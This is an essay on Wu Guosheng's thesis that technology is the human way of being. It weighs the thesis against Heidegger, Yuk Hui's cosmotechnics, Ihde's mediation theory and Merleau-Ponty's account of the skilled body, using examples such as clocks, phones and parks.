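# Wu Guosheng on technology as the human way of being

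## Who Wu Guosheng is and what he claims about technology

Wu Guosheng (吴国盛, born in 1964) is a Chinese historian and philosopher of science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He argues that technology is the human way of being (存在方式). In his view, tools are part of what people are, rather than merely things they own and use. This makes humans technical beings, whose techniques and tools form their way of living.

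Wu came to philosophy from physics. He entered Peking University at 15 to study space physics, according to *Prof. Wu Guosheng expounds “humanistic source of science”* (2016), a lecture report from SUSTech, a university in Shenzhen. According to Peking University's profile *Wu Guosheng* (2020), he received a degree in geophysics in 1983 and a master's in philosophy in 1986. He earned a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, held a research post there from 1997 to 1999, and was then a professor at Peking University until 2016. He later became founding director of Tsinghua's Department of the History of Science, and he also directs the university's science museum. His doctoral dissertation, "Technology and Metaphysics", won a national award in 2001.

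Most of his books are about science and its history, including *Greek Spatial Concepts* (1994), *The Journey of Science* (1995) and *What is Science* (2016). His book on technology is 《技术哲学讲演录》, *Lectures on the Philosophy of Technology*. Tsinghua University's *Wu Guosheng* and Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Wu Guosheng* both date it to 2009, although the Harvard-Yenching list gives the years of later editions for several of his other books.

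Liu Baojie's *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* (2026) recounts that Chen Changshu, the field's founding figure in China, defined philosophy of technology in 1983 as the study of the general laws of transforming nature. The school that formed around Chen at three universities in the north-east made technological innovation its central topic. On this view, technology is something humans do to nature, whereas Wu asks what it does to humans. Yi, in *“Techno-Foundationalism” Served as a “Ladder” and a “Platform”*, distinguishes three views of technology: a common-sense view, which generalises from experience; an epistemological view, which begins from our knowledge of technology; and a "metaphysical" view, which explains technology through the human essence. Wu's thesis belongs with the metaphysical view, though he also explains the human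 through technology.

### Phenomenology and "way of being"

Wu works in phenomenology, the philosophical method that starts from how things show themselves in experience. Edmund Husserl founded it in Germany at the start of the twentieth century, and Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty reworked it. 劉 (Liu Zheng) explains in *寓於身體*, a study of technology, ethics and the body with a preface by Wu, that the phenomenologist first sets aside the "natural attitude", the everyday assumption that the world lies there ready-made and independent of us. The phenomenologist then describes the world as people find it in the course of living. Someone hurrying to a station, for example, experiences the road as a way to the train, and only on reflection as a paved surface of a certain length. Heidegger calls human existence seen in this light being-in-the-world, meaning that a person does not first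 exist and then enter a world.

A way of being is how something exists, as opposed to what it owns or uses. To call technology a human way of being is to claim that it is more like literacy than like a coat. A person who gives away a coat remains much the same, but someone who has learned to read can no longer choose to see words as mere marks. Literacy has changed how the world appears to them and what they can want from it.

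### The thesis and the argument for it

In *Technology, Environment and Human Being* (Wu 2013), an interview that a landscape architecture journal printed in Chinese and English, Wu argues that technology has a certain autonomy and a power to act (能动性, which the English version renders as "dynamism"). By this he means that tools change the people who use them, and that no designer or inventor can foresee exactly what a new technology will bring. He rejects what philosophers call the instrumental view, which he says people used to hold, that technology is a passive, neutral means to ends people already have. For example, he claims that the logic of the clock led people to form the idea of being on time, whereas on the instrumental view people already want to be on time and clocks help them.

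Wu best states his own position when he writes that "through technology, people and the environment always stand in a dynamic relation". The word "always" (始终), which the English version omits, rules out an earlier stage in which people dealt with their surroundings bare-handed before picking up tools.

Wu comes closest to the short formula when he says that "humans become human through technology" (人类通过技术变成人), but he is explaining the view of Lewis Mumford, the American historian of cities and technology. Wu credits Mumford's ideas with considerable philosophical depth, which doesn't mean he accepts all of them. In the published English translation, people become human because they can "take advantage of technology". This wording is closer to the instrumental view, even though the journal lists Wu as the translation's proofreader.

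The formula that technology is the human way of being therefore goes a step further than the interview does. An argument for it can draw on what Wu says there, but it needs additions:

1. Technology changes the people who use it as well as the things they use it on. Wu states this outright.
2. The changes reach people's ends as well as their powers. Wu supplies a case, the clock; the general claim is an extension of it.
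3. People live and act in a place before they form theories about it. Wu says this of space: the space people live in comes first, and the abstract space of mathematics comes second.
4. This living and acting always runs through techniques. Wu's "always" sentence comes near, though it covers only the relation between people and their environment.
5. Humans have no nature that stands complete before they act. They become what they are through what they do. Wu does not argue for this in the interview; the nearest thing is Mumford's idea, as he reports it, that people achieve themselves through technology.
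6. So techniques belong to what humans are, and technology is their way of being. This follows from steps 4 and 5. Wu does not draw the conclusion in these words.

The argument depends most on step 5. Someone who believes in a fixed biological human nature can accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion. They would say that clocks made people punctual in the way that exercise makes them strong, and that neither turned them into a different kind of creature.

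Much also depends on what counts as a technique, a word Wu tends to use broadly without drawing a boundary. He notes with approval that Mumford looked beyond tools to utensils, and he reports Mumford's view that the real meaning of both the pyramids and the space shuttle lay in the social organisation behind them. His own examples of made spaces include Greek squares and theatres and the cafés of Paris, which he ties to the politics and culture of their times, but he calls them creations, not technologies. He says less about the body, though he observes that moving a finger on a touch screen almost coincides with willing. His preface to Liu Zheng's book, dated July 2025, praises it as an important breakthrough in Chinese-language scholarship. He summarises the book's claim that technology has its source in the skill of the perceiving body, but does not restate it as his own.

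### Is the thesis trivial?

The thesis becomes less informative as the meaning of "technology" broadens. If the word covers walking, praying and running a café, then "humans exist technically" amounts to "humans do things". Even with a narrower meaning, the claim can sound stale. Zwier and de Boer (2024) point out in *Articulating the Phenomenological Legacy of the Philosophy of Technology* that almost any textbook in the field opens with a similar remark, such as that technology fundamentally shapes the human condition.

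One remedy is to restrict the word "technology". The Japanese philosopher 直江 (Naoe), in *技術という媒体*, observes that it covers everything from knacks and arts to engineering. For his own purposes, he limits it to artefacts such as tools and machines, together with the skill and intelligence needed to make and use them. This gives the thesis definite content, but it leaves out bodily skills that involve no artefact. Wolff, in *“Technology” as the Critical Social Theory of Human Technicity*, keeps the broad meaning. He proposes an interdisciplinary social theory of the "technicity" of human agency, covering both individual and social action, so that the detail comes from the study of action rather than from the general word.

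Wu does not address the charge of triviality in the interview, but his clock example is the best answer to it. The claim that clocks gave people the idea of punctuality could be false, so it is not trivial. It may be partly false. Monasteries rang bells for prayer at set hours long before mechanical clocks existed, which suggests that a demand for regular time came first and helped bring about the mechanical clock. A defender of Wu can reply that bells and prayer timetables are techniques too. That is fair, but each such reply broadens the meaning of "technique". The thesis keeps its content only where someone can name the technique and the habit or aim that came from it.

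This objection comes out of a long dispute in the discipline. The "empirical turn", a programme first proposed by the Dutch philosophers Kroes and Meijers, grew out of criticism of the so-called classical philosophy of technology. Yao (2020), in *Re-understanding Empirical Turn*, written in Wu's own department, argues that this criticism was aimed mainly at the phenomenological tradition that Heidegger began and in which Wu works. North American philosophers have had a similar debate about "Technology", capitalised and singular, versus "technologies" in the plural. Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, find those debates often unproductive and argue that both camps want the same thing, a free relationship between human existence and technology. Wu's thesis is about Technology in the singular, but he needs evidence from particular cases, such as clocks, phones and cafés.

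### Animals that use tools

Chimpanzees fish for termites with stems, and New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs, so if using tools were enough to make a technical being, humans would not be the only ones. The simplest reply is that Wu's thesis describes how humans exist and doesn't require them to be unique. A crow whose life depended on its hooks might to that extent be a technical being as well.

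Mumford, as Wu reports him, gives a more ambitious answer, that the key to technology is self-making and toolmaking comes second. He claims that people used metal for necklaces and rings before knives and ploughs, and domesticated flowers before barley, wheat or maize. On this account, humans are set apart by their use of techniques to cultivate themselves, which a crow after a grub does not do. The claim about metal has some support, since beads and pendants are among the oldest known copper objects. But the earliest crops that archaeologists have found in the Near East are cereals and pulses, which counts against the claim about flowers.

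Mumford's answer also creates a problem for the thesis it defends. He holds that the mind makes humans human, and that technology expresses the way people tame themselves from within. If so, the mind comes before technology. But if technology forms the human, the mind must depend at least partly on technology, as it does in Wu's account of the clock. Wu can therefore use Mumford's answer against the crow example, but he cannot accept all of Mumford's picture of the mind and keep step 6.

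### Company or constitution?

The presence of technology in every human society does not by itself show that technology makes human life what it is. All peoples have also had shadows and colds, and these don't make human life what it is.

The reply most in keeping with phenomenology is to consider what would remain if the thing were taken away. Without colds, people would live as they do now, in better health, but life without fire, shelter, clothing, writing and every measure of time would be hard to recognise as the same life with fewer objects in it. 直江 (Naoe) supports this reply by treating technology as a medium, which cannot work in one direction only because it affects both the world people have and their grasp of it. The reply is made on Wu's behalf and builds on his claim that lived space precedes the space of theory.

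The argument establishes dependence, but it does not single technology out. Language would pass the same test, and so would labour, which has its own philosophical tradition. In *从必然王国向自由王国飞跃的历史力量*, a paper on Marx, 李 and 张 (Li and Zhang, 2018) describe free labour as human 存在方式 ("way of being"), the same wording as the formula about technology. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase can mean "the human way of being" or "a human way of being". If Wu means "a", technology and labour can both qualify, and the argument supports the claim fairly well. If he means "the", he would have to show that labour and language are themselves forms of technique, and the triviality objection would return.

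Work in Wu's own tradition also raises difficulties for his thesis. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, reads Heidegger as holding that modern technology prevents people from encountering their own essence, which would be strange if that essence were simply technology. Wei and Ma, in *An Investigation of Cyborg’s Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology*, argue that cyborg technology, which joins devices closely to the people who use them, has so far not fundamentally changed the form of human existence in daily life. A defender can answer that the thesis concerns having techniques at all, whatever they are, but then no single invention, however important, could count for or against it.

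### Technology and science

If technology is how humans exist, every people has it, but Wu does not think the same is true of science. According to *Wu Guosheng* (2016), a summary by the Chinese science-outreach body Future Forum, he presented science in a 2016 lecture as the first embodiment of the Western "humanistic spirit", with the freedom of learning at its centre. SUSTech reports that in Shenzhen that autumn he argued that science is in essence one of the humanities, that it arose only in ancient Greece, and that ancient China had none. He compared Greek with Chinese mathematics to show where the scientific spirit came from.

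Both lectures were about science, and the contrast with technology comes from reading them alongside the 2013 interview, which is consistent with them. Chinese porcelain and canal-building are advanced technology, but they are not evidence of science as Wu defines it, which is learning that people pursue freely and for its own sake. This conclusion depends heavily on his definition. Historians who use a broader one find scientific breakthroughs in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China as well as in Greece.

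Wu connects the two subjects in his remarks on space. He considers mathematical space, the kind natural science uses, secondary to the places people build and live in. He adds that the Paris café may even have been a birthplace of modern scientific knowledge.

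## What Wu takes from Heidegger: the hammer and the power station

Wu's view that lived space comes before mathematical space has a close precedent in Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which describes people as busy with useful things before they measure anything. The book supports Wu's thesis up to a point. Heidegger's 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" returns to the subject of technology with a much darker example and raises a difficulty for the thesis.

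How much Wu took from either text must partly be inferred. Tsinghua's profile of him lists the phenomenological philosophy of science and technology among his research interests, but the 2013 interview is not a commentary on Heidegger. Where the two agree, Wu may have learned the point from Heidegger, from Mumford or from his own work in the history of science.

### The hammer

A carpenter who is hammering doesn't study the hammer or think about its weight, because his attention is on the board and the nail. Heidegger calls the way the hammer is present to the carpenter readiness-to-hand. He contrasts it with presence-at-hand, the way a thing is present to someone who merely inspects it, as an object with a certain weight, colour and shape. For Heidegger, the carpenter knows the hammer best by using it, and it comes into view as a lump of wood and metal when the use stops. This reverses the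 common-sense view that the hammer is first a lump of wood and metal, to which people later add a use.

A tool is ready-to-hand only in relation to other things. A hammer is for driving nails, the nails fasten boards, the boards make a roof, and the roof keeps off the rain. Each item is what it is because of its place in this network. In a world with nothing to fasten, a hammer would be an oddly shaped weight. The chain ends in a way for someone to live, in this case under shelter, which is not itself a tool. The network also extends into nature. The hammer refers to the iron and wood it is made of, and Heidegger writes that people at work encounter the forest as timber and the river as water-power.

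People usually notice the network only when a tool breaks or is missing, or when something gets in the way. If the head flies off the hammer, the carpenter looks at the hammer as an object and also becomes aware of the unfinished roof and the coming rain. In Li and Hu's present-day version, a student in a library is using AI to plan a course paper. When the program stops loading, the student's attention moves from the text on the screen to the restart button, or to the Wi-Fi and the library's information desk.

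The example supports the claim that people exist in a world already organised by equipment. The breakdown exposes a network that the worker was already relying on. The worker could not have built up this network from neutral objects, one at a time, because each piece makes sense as equipment only along with the others. The argument is convincing for workshops, kitchens and libraries, but less so for the whole of life. A parent comforting a child isn't handling equipment, and Heidegger says that people encounter one another differently from how they encounter tools.

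### The hammer and Wu's clock

Wu's remark that moving a finger on a touch screen almost coincides with willing describes readiness-to-hand well, since the user stops noticing the glass, just as someone hammering stops noticing the hammer. His claim that people always relate to their environment through technology also fits Heidegger's account, in which nobody starts from bare objects.

Late in *Being and Time*, Heidegger argues that people can have clocks because they already reckon with time, for example by the position of the sun. Wu instead argues that the clock gave people the idea of punctuality. The two claims are compatible if Heidegger means reckoning with time in general and Wu means one particular habit. Even so, Wu adds something that the hammer example lacks. The hammer does not change what the carpenter wants, which is a roof, whereas Wu's clock gives people a new aim. Wu needs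 this addition because he claims that equipment forms people, and the hammer example shows only that they depend on it.

### The power station on the Rhine

Heidegger's 1953 lecture begins with the definition most people would give, that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He accepts this as correct but thinks it misses the essence of technology. He argues that making is a way of bringing something into view, as when a silversmith who makes a chalice lets the silver appear as a chalice. He concludes that technology is a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things show up as what they are. Zhu (2019), in *Is Heidegger a Technical Essentialist?*, points out that Aristotle had already counted technê, the Greek word for skilled making, among five ways of arriving at truth.

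Heidegger then describes a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river supply water pressure, which turns the turbines. The turbines drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables distributes it. The old wooden bridge that had joined the two banks for centuries was technology too, but its builders fitted it to the river. Now the river appears as the part of the power station that supplies the pressure. He says much the same about the windmill, which turns when the wind blows but doesn't store the wind's energy.

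Heidegger calls this modern way of revealing *Ge-stell*, usually translated as "enframing". Sanderson, in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, explains that the ordinary German word means a frame or rack, that *stellen* means to place or supply, and that the prefix suggests gathering. Enframing gathers everything into what Heidegger calls standing-reserve, a stock of supplies that matters only because it is on call. Current in the grid, for example, is available to anyone for any use, unlike the carpenter's hammer, which belongs to a particular job.

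People can become stock as well. Heidegger mentions the expression "human resources", which was already in use in the 1950s, and a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works at the command of the timber industry. As Sanderson reads him, Heidegger worries less about pollution and nuclear war than about humans, who are by nature able to see the world in different ways, coming to see only resources. Sanderson argues that this habit is hard to escape. His example is a campaign to save the trees in a state park because hikers need somewhere to relax, which only replaces one use of the trees with another.

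The historical contrast is less sharp than Heidegger makes it. At Las Médulas in Spain, Roman engineers stored water in reservoirs and released it to wash away whole hillsides for gold, which looks like enframing some seventeen centuries before the steam engine. *Being and Time* is also a problem, because in it the river is already water-power before anyone builds a power station. Li and Hu see the difficulty and cite the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who read the equipment in that book as a halfway stage between Greek technê and modern technology. That may explain how Heidegger's thought developed, but it makes the difference between bridge and power station a matter of degree, and Heidegger needs it to be more than that. Feenberg, in *The Question Concerning Technê*, observes that Heidegger insists on the contrast between the ancient and the modern throughout the lecture.

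### What Wu shares with the lecture and what he changes

Wu agrees with Heidegger that technology is more than a neutral means. He applies a similar thought to ethics in his preface to Liu Zheng's book, where he objects that the traditional ethics of technology connects ethics with technology only through technology's consequences and misses a deeper, internal link. His claim that no inventor can foresee what a technology will bring also recalls Heidegger's view that people take part in revealing but don't control it.

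In the interview, however, Wu locates the power in particular technologies, such as the clock. Heidegger holds that the essence of technology is nothing technological. In his view, turbines do not produce enframing; people build them because the river already appears to them as a source of energy. Dahlstrom, in *Im-position*, notes that Heidegger at first offers no argument for the claim about essence, only the comparison that the essence of a tree is not itself a tree. Wu's version is easier to test, because a historian can look for habits that spread along with clocks. It is much harder to say what would count as evidence that a way of revealing came before the machines.

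Wu's formula also does not distinguish the bridge from the power station. If technology is the human way of being, that was true for the builders of both, and the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Wu seems to have misgivings about the modern age, judging by the title of his 1999 book, *Worried Thinking about Modernization*. But to derive this worry from his thesis, he would need a further premise about what is peculiar to modern technology, and enframing is the obvious candidate.

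### Is the "human way of being" just a human activity?

Heidegger calls the definition of technology as a human activity correct but insufficient. Wu's thesis that technology is the human way of being can look like a more emphatic version of that definition. Whether it is depends on what "way of being" means. If Wu means that humans are distinguished by how constantly they make and use things, Heidegger would also call the thesis correct but insufficient, because it leaves out how the world appears to those who live this way.

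Wu may instead mean that it is through their techniques that people have a world at all. This reading fits the lecture much better. Heidegger does say that revealing is "never a human handiwork", but he means that people neither produce it nor have it at their command. He still thinks that revealing needs people. Similarly, speaking a mother tongue is a human way of being, although no speaker invented the language. The clock example favours this reading of Wu, because in it the clock changes what a day is like for people and what they expect of one another.

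Heidegger still differs from Wu in treating technology as only one of several ways of revealing open to humans. Zhu emphasises that Heidegger considers art a more original way of revealing than enframing, and that the hope of rescue lies partly in art. Wu could reply that art is itself a technique, as it was for the Greeks, who used the word technê for both. This would make Wu's thesis compatible with Heidegger's lecture, but only if "technology" is defined so broadly that the thesis looks trivial.

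### Can a technical being stand back from enframing?

Even if technology is how humans exist, they could leave enframing behind and still use tools, much as someone can give up a dialect and still speak. The old bridge is an example of technology without enframing. A person who got free of all technology would, it seems, have stopped living as a human being, but the same doesn't follow for a person who got free only of enframing.

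Heidegger wanted what he called a free relation to technology. Li and Hu defend the possibility of one using the idea of a horizon, the background understanding that lets things make sense to people. They argue that no horizon is permanent, since the Greeks had a different one from ours, and that none has an ultimate foundation. They return to the student in the library and imagine that he learns he has a terminal illness. The computer and the course paper, familiar a minute earlier, may suddenly seem strange and pointless. They infer that people are always free to choose another horizon.

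The inference is too strong. The example shows that a horizon can collapse, but the student did not choose the collapse and has no replacement for the horizon. The inference is also hard to reconcile with Heidegger's view that nobody controls how things reveal themselves. Li and Hu do establish that enframing has a history and so need not last. They also suggest that a rescue becomes more likely as the danger grows, but this is a hope they take from Heidegger, and the argument doesn't support it.

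On Sanderson's more modest account, the free relation means being as free to put a device down as to pick it up, and remembering that enframing is only one of many ways to see the world. He adds that moving to a cabin off the grid would be no escape, because the person would be demanding that nature supply freedom, as others demand that it supply power. But he also remarks that people take holidays to "recharge" for work, which suggests that putting the phone away may not be enough either. Plunkett finds a fuller alternative in what Heidegger calls dwelling, a way of living in which people can encounter their own essence.

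The hammer suggests how far a technical being can stand back from technology. When it breaks, the carpenter examines it while still standing on a ladder in a half-built house. People can examine any part of their equipment in this way, but never all of it at once. Enframing is harder to stand back from because its breakdowns tend to reinforce it. A power cut makes everyone notice the grid, but most people respond by wanting a more reliable supply. On Wu's view, then, people can stand back from technology, but this takes reflection as well as a breakdown, and they go on using technology while they reflect.

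### Does technology have one essence?

Heidegger's critics object to the idea that technology has an essence. The American philosopher Don Ihde argues that technology has varied too much over its history for a single analysis to fit, and Feenberg argues that Heidegger's approach hides that history. Zhao and Guo (2004), in *我们如何谈论技术的本质* ("How we talk about the essence of technology"), ask what knives, ploughs, dams, telephones, maps and nuclear weapons have in common. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of family resemblance, the idea that members of a group can resemble one another in overlapping ways without one feature common to all.

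Zhu replies that the critics have misunderstood the word "essence". In the traditional sense, the essence of trees is a universal, a feature all trees share. Heidegger asks what makes such a universal possible. People can abstract a common feature only from things that remain present, and things remain present only through a continuing process in which they come to be what they are. Heidegger calls this process essence. Zhu supports this reading by noting that the German noun for essence, *Wesen*, comes from a verb meaning to last or go on, and appears in words for the running of a household or a state. Heidegger's claim therefore doesn't depend on whether all devices share a feature.

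He also replies that the critics attack only part of what Heidegger says, because the full essence of technology is ambiguous and includes concealment as well as revealing, and the possibility of rescue as well as the danger. He adds that Heidegger's account explains more than the instrumental view does, since it also explains how people came to hold that view. Zhu concludes that Heidegger is a "meta-essentialist", someone who accepts essences in the ordinary sense and looks for the condition behind them.

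This answers the complaint about common features, but part of Ihde's objection still stands. Heidegger still says that modern technology as a whole reveals things as stock, and an observer may doubt whether that is true of a space telescope or a hearing aid. If no example could count against the claim, it tells us little about any actual machine. Li and Hu recount a dispute in which examples do matter. Heidegger occasionally praised a piece of modern technology. Feenberg answered that one instance doesn't prove a rule, and Iain Thomson, who defends Heidegger, said that one was enough. Thomson is right if the charge is that Heidegger rejected all modern technology, though a single favorable remark does little to change Heidegger's general tone.

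Wu can use Zhu's first reply, because Wu's thesis is about how humans exist and does not require knives and telephones to share a feature. But that reply also implies that examples can't test the thesis, and Wu would be unwise to accept this, because his best evidence is an example, the clock.

### Yuk Hui and cosmotechnics

A different challenge comes from the philosopher Yuk Hui, who lectured in Wu's department at Tsinghua in November 2024, according to his website, Digital Milieu. In his 2016 book *The Question Concerning Technology In China*, Hui agrees that making things is a general human activity, as old as the earliest hominins, but he denies that the philosophical concept of technics is universal. He argues that the concept grew out of Greek philosophy and Greek myths such as that of Prometheus, and that technics as certain European philosophers define it "never existed" in China.

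Hui develops the point against the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. The wheel is a tendency, which efficiency makes more or less inevitable, while whether it has spokes is a fact, which depends on local circumstances. Hui doubts that this distinction can explain why technologies differ so much around the world and why invention has gone at different speeds. He adds cosmology, a culture's understanding of the order of the universe, to the explanation. By "cosmotechnics" he means the way a culture's technical activities unite its cosmic order with its moral order, so there are many cosmotechnics rather than one technology.

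Hui draws on Heidegger but also criticises him. In notebooks from the 1940s, Heidegger described technology as necessarily "international" and thinking as rooted in one home and one people, which sounds ugly coming from a former member of the Nazi party. He also predicted that China would become "free" for technology under communism, which Hui takes to mean unable to reflect on it. Hui thinks that Chinese philosophers who rely on Heidegger's history of the West will reach an impasse. *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) describes globalisation as the promotion of a regional worldview to a supposedly global one.

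The criticism applies to Wu, who regards science as a Greek achievement that ancient China lacked, yet speaks of technology as belonging to human beings as such. Hui would ask why technology should be any less local than science. The clock is a good test case. In the 1090s the official Su Song completed a water-driven astronomical clock at Kaifeng, the Song dynasty's capital. It served the court, which treated the movements of the heavens as a matter of state, and it did not give the city's workers European factory hours. If clocks have a "logic" that leads to punctuality, its effect evidently depends on the society around them. Cosmology may explain the difference, but a simpler possible explanation is that Kaifeng had only one clock tower, while European towns eventually had clocks on their churches and, later, people carried pocket watches.

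Wu could reasonably reply that people can live technically without a concept of technics, just as they can speak grammatically without a concept of grammar, and that his thesis is about how they live. Hui can answer that cosmology shapes practice too, and Su Song's clock is some evidence for that. But the Institute of Network Cultures (2017), introducing an interview with Hui, remarks that his main references are Heidegger and the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, and that he has not managed to distinguish China from Europe. This weakness shows how difficult Hui's project is, but it doesn't show that technology means the same thing everywhere. Wu can still claim that all humans are technical beings, but any claim about how techniques shape them, such as the one about clocks and punctuality, needs evidence from each culture he applies it to.

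## How technology shapes bodies and surroundings

In his 2013 interview, Wu gives several examples besides the clock, including mountains, nature reserves, cheap housing and the Ford car. The interviewers begin by asking why technologies that people invented for comfort have also polluted the environment. Wu answers that technology has always acted back on people and their surroundings, although this became obvious only with industry. On the instrumental view, by contrast, the tools are neutral and people have used them badly.

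In *道德物化溯源*, an essay on the origins of the idea that things can carry morality, Wang Xiaowei says the National Rifle Association's slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" sums up the common-sense view that technology is neutral. A gun doesn't fire itself, but it matters morally even if the man who fires it is alone to blame. A man who loses his temper with a gun in his hand can do something he could not have done with his fists, and he may also start to see the person in front of him as a target.

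Some critics of neutrality go further. According to Oxford University Press' *The Ethics of Artifacts*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner holds that artefacts literally embody the moral and political values of their designers. His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses built to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers. Other scholars have disputed the story, partly because the rules banned buses from the parkways anyway. A low bridge blocks tall buses whatever its builder intended. Wu's argument doesn't depend on designers' intentions, because he stresses what they fail to foresee.

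### Mountains, parks and cities

Wu mentions the old Chinese story of the Foolish Old Man, who sets out with his family to dig away two mountains that block his way, which gods eventually carry off. Wu takes the story as a myth from a time when people thought they could only imitate and follow nature, whereas human technology has now become a geological force. The contrast holds better for the scale of technology than for people's ambition to change nature, since engineers at Dujiangyan in Sichuan cut a channel through a hillside in the third century BC to divert part of the Min River. Farmers on the plain below still depend on it.

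Wu argues that even the wilderness of a nature reserve is a landscape designed to suit an artist's eye. Americans laid out their reserves so that people could relax there and recover from the pressures of industrial civilisation, but he doubts how far a designed place can give that relief. The history of Yosemite Valley supports his claim about design. The Ahwahneechee people helped create the valley's open meadows by burning off the undergrowth, and it looked empty to later visitors because newcomers had driven most of the Ahwahneechee out.

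Later in the interview, Wu goes further and claims that protecting nature is the same kind of act as conquering it. He asks how people could protect nature if they belong to it, and thinks they are protecting themselves and their way of living instead. But someone can belong to a family and still protect it. Wu is more convincing when he says that people who design nature use technology to realise the nature they have in mind.

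Asked by interviewers about the Bauhaus, the German design school whose plain, cheap style developers later copied for housing, Wu says that squares and circles suit modern technology's drive for efficiency, so one can judge how modern a city is by how geometrical its buildings are. He doesn't condemn the style, and says that in a time of scarcity, chasing originality might well have been the greater "evil". He objects when the efficient solution becomes the only one, and he blames the poor state of China's cities largely on this, along with a cultural habit of favouring unity over diversity. He also sees both benefits and harms in the Ford car, which turned a luxury into an everyday article and gave people freedom and convenience, but also brought pollution, energy use and sameness. Wu gives no overall verdict. He advises people to look for the way of life appropriate to their own time and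 place, and he ranks the appropriate above the correct.

The reserve, the apartment block and the car mostly show that technology remakes people's surroundings, and a defender of the instrumental view can accept that. To show that technology also remakes people, Wu needs to explain what happens between a person and a device.

### Four relations with one phone

Philosophers of technology offer such an account, which they call mediation. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2021) explains it as the idea that technology changes how people perceive themselves, their actions and their relationship to the world. The idea covers simple things as well as complicated ones, and *Technological Mediation and Ethics* gives hammers, glasses and fountain pens as examples. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Don Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technology. Liu Zheng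 (2023) lists them in *Technological Mediation Theory and the Moral Suspension Problem* as embodiment, hermeneutic, alterity and background relations. According to the university's programme, Ihde lectured at Peking University in April 2006, when Wu was a professor there, but Wu doesn't mention him in the interview.

A phone, which many people now also use as their clock, can stand in all four relations to its owner in a single morning. When the alarm rings, she silences the phone and perhaps swears at it. She is dealing with the phone itself, almost as if it were someone, and Ihde calls this an alterity relation. She then reads 7:40 on the screen and knows that her bus, which she can't see, leaves in ten minutes. This is a hermeneutic relation, in which people learn about the world by reading a device. It takes training, as when children learn to tell the time. On the way to the stop she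 calls a friend and listens to the friend's voice, hardly noticing the phone, which has become part of her means of hearing. This is an embodiment relation, for which glasses are the usual example. Throughout the morning, the phone also keeps its clock in step with the network. She relies on this without paying it any attention, so it is a background relation, like the one people have with central heating.

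Each relation changes something. The call lets someone hear a friend across the city but not see her face. Someone who reads the figure 7:40 knows exactly how long to wait for the bus but learns nothing from it about the rain. The background relation is the easiest to overlook, but someone who trusts her alarm sleeps differently from someone who doesn't.

Blok (2024), in *Ecological Hermeneutic Phenomenology*, objects that concentrating on single artefacts and how they mediate experience neglects the environmental, political and economic side of human life. This is a fair criticism of the phone example, which leaves out the bus company and the employer who expects her at half past eight. It applies less to Wu, whose remarks on cities include scarcity and national culture, though he says little there about how people use buildings.

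### The minute hand and the factory bell

Understanding the clock takes both kinds of analysis. As something people read, it made a new kind of lateness possible. Early mechanical clocks usually had only an hour hand, or no dial at all, and minute hands became common only after Christiaan Huygens invented the pendulum clock in 1656. A minute hand lets two people agree that one of them is three minutes late, which they couldn't do with an hour hand alone. This provides a mechanism for Wu's claim, and it doesn't depend on clocks having created the wish for regular hours, which monks already had.

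Factory punctuality depended on people who had reasons to enforce it as well as on clocks. The historian E. P. Thompson described in 1967 how British employers used bells, fines and timesheets to drill workers in clock time. In one account he quotes, the masters put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and workers were afraid to carry their own watches.

Clocks had other effects too. In Dugan's *The escape from nature which clocks and machines gave*, the historian Simon Schaffer explains that people living by clock time no longer followed natural rhythms, and that clockmaking supplied skills many other industries needed. The second effect fits Wu's point about foresight, since it had nothing to do with telling the time and a clockmaker could hardly have planned it.

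### The skilled body

Liu Zheng starts with the body that learns to use devices such as phones and clocks, rather than with the devices themselves. In his preface to Liu's book, Wu criticizes an ethics that looks only at consequences, and his complaint is partly fair. Liu's introduction describes ethics as lagging behind events, and one of his examples is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, whose gene-edited babies became public knowledge in 2018. But critics condemned that experiment for more than its consequences, including the lack of properly informed consent from the parents. Wu himself judges the Ford car almost entirely by its effects.

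Wu sees unusual potential for an alternative in Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who put the perceiving body at the centre of his philosophy, although Liu concedes that Merleau-Ponty did not deal explicitly with technology or ethics. The alternative begins from the difference between the body as a doctor examines it and the body as a person experiences it. As Liu (2025) explains in *When Merleau-Ponty Encounters Fazang*, people move their hands and feet without calculating their position. Merleau-Ponty calls this practical grasp of one's own body the body schema, and he calls the way a moving body aims at things motor intentionality.

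Much of Merleau-Ponty's evidence comes from Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury. Schneider could put his hand straight to a mosquito bite and scratch it, but he could not make specific movements on request. Merleau-Ponty argued that the connection between Schneider's intellect and muscles had broken down, though neither was itself at fault. The argument depends heavily on this one patient, and some later neurologists have doubted whether his symptoms were genuine. Ordinary skills also illustrate the point, as when a practised typist can hit the right keys but often can't say where the letters are.

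A tool can become part of the body schema. A blind person used to a cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip rather than the handle in the palm. This is Ihde's embodiment relation described in terms of the body, and it helps to explain Wu's remark about the touch screen and the will. Liu quotes Merleau-Ponty's statement that "Every technique is a 'technique of the body'" and concludes that technology comes from bodily skill.

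If Liu is right, skill comes before devices, and technology is the human way of being only if skill counts as technology. Hoel and Carusi offer an alternative in *Merleau-Ponty and the Measuring Body*. According to Liu, they hold that bodies, tools and surroundings form one perceiving system, which tools help to constitute.

Liu traces ethics, like technology, to the body, because he thinks bodies have norms of their own before anyone lays down a rule. Merleau-Ponty observed that a painting in a gallery has a best viewing distance, and a visitor who stands too close feels this and steps back. Liu describes such responses as answers to an "invitation" from things and from other people. For Liu, skill and norm are two sides of one bodily activity, related through what Merleau-Ponty calls reversibility. When one hand touches the other, either can do the touching or feel the touch.

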